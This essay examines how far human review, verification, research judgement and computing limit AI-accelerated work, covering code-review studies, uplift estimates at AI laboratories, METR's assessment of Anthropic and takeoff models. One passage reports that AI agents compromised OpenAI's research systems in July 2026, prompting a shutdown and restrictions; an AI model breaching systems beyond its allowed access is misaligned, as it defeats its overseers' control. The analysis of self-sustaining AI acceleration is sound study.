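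It is less clear how much this shortage of understanding slows technology. A faster algorithm runs just as fast when nobody understands the proof behind it, and mathematicians relied on the classification of finite simple groups for decades though none of them had mastered all of it. A later AI can also build on a proof that no human has read. Cohn would answer that people who don't understand a subject can't work out which answers they need. This seems right about choosing what to study next, but people can still use results they already have.

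### A conference with twice as many papers

The proof checker Lean can't assess whether a theorem is interesting, so conferences still need people to select papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, or more if they did nothing, and limited each author to five. The list STOC later posted has 1,665 submissions.

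With 99 committee members, the load rises from about eight papers per member to 17. The actual reading load is higher, because several people normally read each paper. Submissions are rising at other conferences too. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, went from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. The five-paper limit can stop one person from flooding a conference, but it doesn't limit the number of authors.

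STOC also requires a 20 to 30 minute video of an author explaining the work. This rule puts most of the extra work on authors. Someone who understands the paper can record a talk in an afternoon, but someone who only prompted a model will struggle. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, so the committee may judge fewer than 1,665 papers. It will announce its decisions in February 2027.

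### Who reviews the code?

Programmers have long checked each other's work. Someone who wants to change a program submits a pull request, and a colleague usually reviews the change before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21 a month to 44.

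The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The table converts the reported percentages into counts, starting from 100 pull requests before the rise.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19 | 260 |
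| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, mostly by approving them without comment. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The company avoided a growing backlog by letting much of the code skip human review, so the human bottleneck slowed output much less than would be expected if every change had to wait for a human reviewer.

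Pull requests labelled as AI-written still took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than others of similar size by the same author. Queues cause delays even when a team has enough capacity to keep up. If work arrives at random and review times vary, a standard formula gives the average time to finish a review, including waiting, as 1/(c − a) days, where c is the number of reviews the team can do in a day and a is the number that arrive. A team that can do ten a day takes an average of a fifth of a day when five arrive daily, one day when nine arrive, and two days when 9.5 arrive.

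He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. Either many of the old human reviews were unnecessary or the damage takes longer to appear. The study doesn't settle which, because it didn't measure security holes, outages or how hard the code will be to maintain. The company chose to use AI heavily and set no limit on spending, so most firms would probably see smaller effects.

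In open-source software, by contrast, human review of AI-written code became more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 more than half of the accepted changes written by AI agents had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. But 40% of the agents' changes were examined only by the developer who ran the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. AI code gets more independent scrutiny than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if not.

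Reviewers reject a good deal of AI-written code. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. People accepted 71.5% of them and closed 21.6% without using them. Acceptance ranged from 43% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers accepted agents' changes faster on average than human ones, although changes from four of the five agents drew more comments. Agents may get simpler tasks, so faster acceptance doesn't show that their code is easier to check.

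Code review also teaches colleagues how a program works. A team that leaves review to automated tools may ship good code for years and then find that nobody knows how to change it. Mathematicians would have a similar problem with a proof that Lean had checked but no person had read.

### The cost of verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a general theory on this problem. They argue that AI keeps lowering the cost of doing a task, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience. What limits growth is then no longer intelligence but people's capacity to check. They sort work into four kinds:

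| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The time people spend checking AI's work limits how much time AI can save. Suppose an analyst takes ten hours to write a report and a colleague takes two hours to check it, for a total of 12 hours. If AI writes the report in almost no time, the total falls to about two hours, a sixfold gain. Even faster writing would add almost nothing. If the colleague trusts the AI less than the analyst and takes four hours to check the report, the gain is only threefold.

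A firm can avoid the limit that human checking puts on its output by skipping the checks, which is why Catalini and colleagues worry most about the runaway risk zone. The firm keeps the savings, while its mistakes may harm customers or the public. They also warn that AI tools check other AI poorly because they share blind spots. If an AI reviewer misses 10 of 100 faults, an independent reviewer who misses one fault in ten would miss about one of those 10, but a second copy of the same AI might miss nearly all of them.

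Their theory treats the human effort needed for verification as much more fixed than it has been in mathematics, where the time needed for formal checking fell from years to hours. People also don't always have to check everything. An inspector who picks 300 items at random from 10,000 and finds no faults can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are faulty. Doubling the output to 20,000 would hardly change the number to inspect. Sampling suits work in which each mistake does limited harm, such as routine customer emails, but not work in which a single mistake can do serious harm, such as bank software, where one faulty line of code could let an attacker in.

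The supply of human checkers may also shrink. People learn to judge work by doing the simpler parts themselves, and Catalini and colleagues argue that automating junior jobs destroys the training of future experts. This is a prediction, and they also expect AI to speed up training through simulated practice. An employer who will need experienced reviewers in 2035 has a reason to keep hiring beginners now, but may hope that a competitor will train them instead.

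Checking is easiest to automate where people can state exactly what counts as success and a computer can test it quickly. Mathematical proofs meet this standard once somebody has correctly written the statement to be proved. Software partly meets it, because automated tests can show that a payment system adds up correctly but may miss a requirement nobody wrote down. For a new drug, the decisive test is what happens in patients, and AI can replace that test only when its predictions about the human body are good enough for regulators to rely on. School curricula and criminal sentences are harder still to check automatically, because people disagree about what a good result would be.

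Approval can stay slow after checking becomes fast, because the person who approves the work also takes responsibility for it. An AI may judge a bridge design more reliably than any engineer, but where the law requires a licensed engineer's signature, construction must still wait for that signature. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to start selling insurance on the work of AI agents. An insurer that pays for mistakes can set its price by reviewing a sample of past work instead of every design, but lawmakers would have to accept insurance in place of the signature.

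## Do people limit the speed of AI research itself?

People probably slow progress least at the leading AI laboratories, where researchers are skilled and mostly eager to use AI. These laboratories also need far fewer permits than drug companies do. They therefore give some idea of how fast research can go when few researchers refuse to use AI and outside rules cause little delay.

Researchers at OpenAI use AI agents heavily. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the median researcher used them only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at customer prices, and agents across the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. In a November sequel with the same main title, OpenAI put the median at $2,400 a day.

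These figures show how much the laboratories use AI, but not how much faster their research goes as a result.

### Developers who felt faster

Asking researchers how much AI speeds up their work is the easiest way to measure the effect, but an experiment from early 2025 suggests that their estimates may be wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source software they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and outside experts predicted a cut of 38–39%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to METR's summary on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics video channel. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

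The tools in that trial are now far out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. But the gap between people's perceived and actual speed is still a reason to distrust surveys. In March 2026, the median respondent to an Anthropic survey reported producing four times as much with AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a true fourfold gain would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four hours in every hour, without getting tired. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

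The programmers in METR's trial thought tasks took about 0.8 times as long with AI, but they took 1.19 times as long, an error of a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce Anthropic's fourfold gain to about 2.7-fold, but the error could easily be larger or smaller in a different group. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative.

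METR has had trouble repeating its trial because many developers no longer want to work without AI. In a later METR survey, engineers and researchers reported that AI roughly doubled their output. A pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the need for a group working without AI by comparing two Anthropic models. Participants spent eight hours speeding up the same model-training program, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

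The pilot measured only part of the gain from AI, the part that comes from using a better model. Its task was also to improve a single number, which is easier than deciding what to research. Even so, it found a large speed-up without relying on anyone's impressions.

### From eight times the code to faster research

Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's effective output.

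Researchers also have to choose experiments, interpret results and talk to each other, so eight times as much code doesn't produce eight times as much research. In Kwa's simplest model, coding and other work each have an exponent equal to the share of time they took before AI:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The exponent is coding's share of researchers' time, which Kwa put at 50% based on the people he asked, though he says he is quite unsure of it. If the share were 30%, output would rise by a factor of 1.9, and if it were 70%, by a factor of 4.3.

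Faster researchers still need computers on which to test their ideas. Kwa borrows a formula from Greenblatt in which the speed of research is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

If the amount of computing stays the same, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5.

This explains why researchers can feel that they are working much faster while their laboratory speeds up less. In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress, and that the acceleration was mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. Kwa thinks this is compatible with an uplift above two, because Anthropic was estimating the pace of the whole laboratory.

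### Why a strict bottleneck would have capped the code

Kwa's calculation is also evidence about human bottlenecks. Suppose a researcher works ten hours, five on coding and five on everything else, and every project needs equal amounts of both. If AI did all the coding instantly, the researcher could spend all ten hours on the other work and finish twice as many projects. Those projects would need twice as much code, and any code beyond that would be useless.

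A strict bottleneck of this kind would therefore have allowed the amount of code to double at most. Since Anthropic's code rose eightfold, either researchers can get some value from extra code without a matching amount of other work, or they write a lot of code that doesn't help.

Kwa repeated the calculation for different elasticities of substitution between coding and other work. Each row shows what would have to be true for the amount of code to rise eightfold.

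| Elasticity | Coding speed per hour, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well coding and other work substitute for each other. When they are poor substitutes, researchers move their time away from coding, so the amount of code can rise eightfold only if AI has made coding enormously faster. A smaller speedup is enough when they are good substitutes, because researchers then spend nearly all their time coding.

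Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff still spend more than 17% of their time coding, which implies an elasticity of at least 0.5. Jones and Tonetti used 0.3 for tasks in the wider economy, so on this evidence the human part of AI research is a weaker bottleneck than their model would assume. Even so, with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely fast coding would raise researcher uplift only to four, and research with a fixed amount of computing would then go about 2.1 times as fast. To speed up research further, AI would have to help with the other half of the job, or the laboratory would need more computers.

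### Is it really eight times as much?

AI may use more lines of code than a person to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who did tasks both with and without AI wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines when they could use it (range 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code now takes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same thing as before, useful code rose only 4.4-fold, and the simple model gives an uplift of 2.1.

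Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent rise in code per person, which was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times, then 8 times. AI probably wrote most of the code even at the start of that period, and the newer models don't seem much wordier.

People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. People at METR have used it to draw diagrams of how the tasks in a project depend on each other, and to redo a project's whole statistical analysis just to check one result. AI probably speeds up this sort of code more than code for a large training run, where a mistake is expensive. When Kwa allowed for such a difference, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

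The model also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but Kwa acknowledges that some may spend too long coding because it has become more fun. Anthropic may reward code because it is easy to count, and some of the extra code may go into products rather than research.

These objections are more serious together than separately. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains is nearly worthless, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold. Researcher uplift is then about 1.6, and research goes only 1.3 times as fast. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. He leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the original estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

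Counts of lines of code can support quite different conclusions, though an eightfold rise is hard to explain if AI research has not sped up at all. A better test is whether the models improve faster.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave METR free access to its models.

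METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests into one scale. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

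The estimate depends on how METR analyses the tests. Other reasonable choices give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so models may not be improving as quickly at messier work.

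METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

That last finding is the most relevant to human limits, but outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It also says that much of the removed evidence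 had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the matter.

Anthropic's own figures had been close to METR's. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

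The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met that threshold, judging by its overall pace and what it expected from future models rather than by what it had observed from current ones.

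The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) works out how much more productive in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

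Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress, and training computing power is still growing at the same rate, then doubling the total pace requires three times as much progress from better methods. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally in finding better methods, so tripling the pace with no extra computing power would take nine times as much labour (3²). With less demanding assumptions, Cotra estimates that it would take about four times as much.

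Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to give researchers more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift may now need to be about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to giving every researcher ten days of time for each day in the outside world. This is different from giving each researcher ten assistants, because the assistants would have to coordinate, as Brooks's programmers did. Hiring alone might never have sped up Anthropic this much.

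The match with the staff's own estimates is weaker support than it looks, because METR's programmers badly misjudged their own productivity. The tenfold figure is also hard to reconcile with Kwa's figure of 2.5 to 3 for the second quarter, though better models since then and help with work other than coding could explain some of the difference. The tenfold figure also depends on an assumption about computing that may be wrong.

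### Did more computing do much of it?

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company with faster researchers has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. If people and AI produce twice as many ideas, the company needs about twice as much computing power to test them.

In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour makes research 1.46 times as fast, doubling computing makes it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. If Anthropic expanded both by the same factor, it would therefore need a researcher uplift of only 2 to double research speed, compared with 3.5 if computing stayed fixed.

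Tadepalli divides the credit in proportion to the exponents, 55% to AI and 45% to computing. METR's 80% then becomes 44% for AI and 36% for extra computing, and the remaining 20% has other causes. These figures come from Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing for training as the main cause, but Tadepalli points out that this doesn't rule out computing for experiments.

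Tadepalli assumes that each extra unit of computing costs the same, but concedes that this is probably false, because chips are scarce and Anthropic also needs them to train models and serve customers. If the cost rises steeply, Anthropic would have bought less computing, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. But that share would reach 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold each time Anthropic doubled its computing.

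Anthropic's spending is broadly consistent with this argument. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone.

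However, a fourfold rise in spending every year doesn't by itself explain why progress sped up. If spending was already growing that fast before October 2025, it was contributing to the earlier, slower progress too. Tadepalli's explanation is correct only if computing for experiments grew faster than before, and total spending can't show whether it did.

Part of the disagreement may be about how to divide the credit between AI and computing. If a restaurant hires a faster cook and then buys a second oven to keep up, the extra meals depend on both. METR may have credited AI with the effect of the extra computing, because the computing was worth buying only once AI had produced more ideas to test. Still, if Tadepalli is right, a limit on computing for research would slow the laboratories considerably, even if their AI systems kept getting better at coding.

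### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI's researchers give its agents some tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI reports that the agents completed an estimated 46% of these without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

Success rates varied widely by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model for users.

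Suppose a researcher has 100 tasks that would each take three hours by hand, or 300 hours in total. An AI agent attempts each task first. The researcher then spends 15 minutes checking each attempt and redoes every failed task from scratch.

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 250 | 1.2 times |
| 46% | 187 | 1.6 times |
| 79% | 88 | 3.4 times |

Real gains could be larger, because a failed attempt may still contain useful work, or smaller, because some failures are hard to spot. The average success rate can also mislead, because if every project needs some inference code, the slow part will soon take up most of the researcher's time.

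A person can also help an agent complete a task that it would fail alone. In the six months before the September report, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure is rough because OpenAI used another AI system to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

AI has replaced some kinds of human help. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels. A researcher with a broken experiment no longer has to wait for a colleague, so AI has removed a human bottleneck in the simplest sense.

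Agents did more of every kind of research work in August than in January, but high-level planning still made up a tiny part of what they wrote. People set OpenAI's priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company still calls humans "central to AI development", though its heaviest users now run up agent bills of $23,000 a day.

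Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). If so, people still lead or share the lead in the other 74%. But Anthropic chose the definition of leading, so outsiders can't compare the figure with OpenAI's.

### When people stopped the machines

People at a laboratory can also slow research on purpose. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions and paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

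On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model further, because early evidence suggested that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the training work the company analysed fell by 59%. But researchers moved other projects onto the idle machines, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

The restrictions slowed work on the most capable model but had much less effect on the total amount of research, because OpenAI found other uses for its computers. However, total computing is an imperfect measure of progress. If experiments on older models teach researchers less, OpenAI lost more than the 15% it didn't replace.

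### What the laboratories lack now

Coding skill no longer seems to be the main constraint on AI research, though agents still write poor inference code. One Anthropic employee told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

Computing and good ideas can partly replace each other. Another employee said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work. But as with drug candidates, choosing better helps more once there are too many to test. A researcher whose ideas work one time in five instead of one in ten gets twice as many improvements from the same computers, which has the same effect as doubling the computing.

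Computing power therefore looks like the tightest limit now, followed by the judgement needed to use it well. Only judgement is a human limit, and AI may weaken it too. Neither is an absolute barrier. In Greenblatt's formula, making researchers ten times as productive with no extra computing power would still make research 3.5 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if labour is a poorer substitute for computing power than the formula assumes, as the employees' remarks suggest.

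Human oversight takes up some of researchers' time, but the only delays visible from outside so far have been short. Oversight would slow research much more if the laboratories decided they had to understand each new system before building the next. Some of their leaders want to move in that direction. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry on 12 September to improve its models more slowly. METR's staff were working at Anthropic at the time, and their data from the following weeks showed no sign that the company had returned to its old pace.

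## How much do human limits change estimates of takeoff speed?

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Cowen expects the US economy to grow about 2.5% a year. Both forecasts could be right, because one is about AI laboratories and the other about the whole economy.

Most forecasts of research takeoff come from mathematical models that include people in only a few ways. People do the research tasks that AI can't do yet, they adopt AI quickly or slowly, and they may decide to hold it back. Changing only those parts of a model shows how much human limits affect its forecast.

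### From 20% of tasks to all of them

Tom Davidson built an early model of this kind for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), he estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.

The model measures AI by effective compute, which is the computing used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson guessed that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. On his best-guess inputs, closing that gap would take about 12 years if people did all the research and about five if AI did a growing share of it. When he varied the inputs in 10,000 simulations, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ran from ten months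 to 12.5 years.

Davidson's median year for AI able to take over all cognitive work was 2043, but computing and algorithms have improved faster than he expected. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with newer data.

In Davidson's model, human limits slow takeoff because people still have to do the research tasks that AI hasn't yet taken over. The model uses the formula derived earlier for the ceiling on output when people can move to the remaining tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67. When AI does 75% of the tasks, research output rises at least fourfold and at most 64-fold. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the wider economy, the maximum would be about sevenfold.

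A simplified calculation shows what this does to the length of the takeoff. Suppose that without AI's help, the share of tasks left to people would fall steadily from 80% to zero over Davidson's 12 years. Suppose also that AI does its own tasks without limit, and that research speeds up in proportion to output. If output is (1/x)^m when people still do a share x of the tasks, the takeoff lasts

12 × 0.8^m / (m + 1) years

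The exponent m depends on the elasticity and on whether researchers can move to the tasks that AI can't do.

| Elasticity | Researchers move | Researchers stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 years | 12 years |
| 0.3 | 3.6 years | 7.6 years |
| 0.67 | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |

These times are too short because the calculation ignores limited computing and ideas getting harder to find, but the differences between them are informative. Human tasks could prevent AI from shortening the takeoff at all only if they were strictly necessary and nobody could switch to them from other work. Researchers who no longer write code can usually plan or interpret more experiments, so the middle column seems closer to how laboratories work. In that column, the takeoff lasts under five years even with the strictest bottleneck.

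Davidson's tests also suggest that the remaining human tasks are not the main uncertainty. He ranked seven inputs by their effect on takeoff speed, and the input for these tasks came sixth. The computing needed to train AI that can do everything came first. The research speedup from doubling the number of researchers came third, and it partly reflects Brooks's problem of coordination.

Scott Alexander tried the interactive version of the model for his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He could remove the explosion by making extra researchers nearly useless or the bottleneck extremely tight, but he thought this required values that didn't match the economic evidence. Switching to generally cautious settings also removed it, even with those two inputs back to normal.

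The model mostly leaves out slow adoption. Davidson counts a task as one AI could "readily" do if organisations could profitably adapt to AI within a year by making this a priority, whether or not they actually do. He manually lengthened the takeoff by about 30% to account for slow use of AI within AI research, slow reassignment of staff and tedious work such as gathering data.

### When the loop sustains itself

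Researchers have used newer models to look for the point at which AI progress could keep accelerating by itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if it continues with no growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs.

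In their model, this happens when the following product is greater than one:

(effect of research on algorithms) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability)

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the effect of research on algorithms at one. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. Judging from past models, a one-point gain requires algorithms to be about 15% more efficient, which requires about 15% more research. For the loop to sustain itself, a model that scores one point higher must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%.

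Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. If AI has since made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they reported in a survey, the gain averages 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high.

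The 9% is also generous because it treats researcher uplift as the speed of research. In Greenblatt's formula, which includes computing for experiments, a fourfold uplift makes research about 2.1 times as fast, a gain of 5% a point. Even the tenfold uplift that Cotra estimated in November would give only about 8% a point over the same 16 points. But these are averages, and the gain from each point seems to be rising. If most of the uplift came with the last few points, the current gain could be above 15% a point, and the paper does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

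Human limits affect this result by reducing how much each one-point improvement in AI raises productivity. If AI writes better code but can't choose experiments, people become the scarce input and each improvement helps less. An improvement can also help less because people don't use it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do as well and as cheaply as people from research that it actually does, since slow adoption or regulation may keep people in the job. Suppose a one-point improvement would raise productivity by 20% if all research staff used the new model, but only half do. The average gain is then about 10%, and the loop falls short of the threshold, even though it would pass if everyone used the model.

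This gap is probably small at OpenAI and Anthropic, where researchers adopt new models quickly. It could be much larger in companies that buy AI, but most of their work doesn't feed back into AI research.

AI may also improve only some of the algorithms involved in training a model. Progress would then speed up briefly and slow down again until AI could improve the others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model.

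### The shrinking set of human tasks

Tadepalli isolates the human limit more clearly, with a model in which a software intelligence explosion requires AI to improve in both capability (the share of research tasks it can do) and efficiency.

Tadepalli calculates one return for efficiency and another for capability. If doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, the return on efficiency is above one, and the gain is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort. The return on capability measures growth in the limit that the remaining human tasks place on research. An explosion requires both returns to be above one.

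| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations with a return above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |

Both returns are above one in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli doesn't treat this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and mostly describe past AI development. Only efficiency falls short in 37% of simulations, and only capability does in 7%. The share with an explosion would rise to only 56% if human-only tasks no longer held research back, compared with about 85% if efficiency were no obstacle.

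So the shrinking set of tasks that only people can do is probably not the tighter limit. The estimate of a high return on capability is based on METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI can complete, judged by how long they would take a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling removes about 60% of the work that still needs a person. Only 46% of the growth in length counts towards the return, because the rest came from extra computing.

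The conclusion holds under much stricter assumptions about bottlenecks. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks. With the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, the central estimate of the return on capability falls from 3.45 to 1.9, and with an elasticity of zero it is still 1.35. At Tadepalli's elasticity, bottlenecks would stop an explosion only if AI took over human tasks less than a third as fast as estimated.

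The model's estimate could be far off if task length is a poor guide to what AI can do. The model assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. An experienced researcher may choose a good research direction in ten minutes, but that doesn't make the choice easy to automate. The model also assumes that laboratories assign work as productively as possible and that the human share can keep shrinking forever. A rule that permanently reserved some research tasks for people would eventually stop the acceleration, though research might speed up a great deal first.

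Tadepalli's larger omission is the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which seems to be the tightest limit on laboratories now. Including it would probably lower the chance of an explosion and make human-only tasks a smaller part of the explanation.

### Coding, judgement and computing

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes experiments in its model, and the main limit on progress changes over time. In the model, AI first automates coding, which lets a laboratory run experiments faster. The laboratory soon has more code than its computers can test, so faster coding helps less and less. Further progress depends on research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. People supply most of that skill until AI matches the best of them.

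Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it partly makes up for scarce computing. But in the central case of the December 2025 model, better taste alone didn't produce an explosion. Each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the one before, so if one doubling took 10 months, the next would take 12. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings sped up instead.

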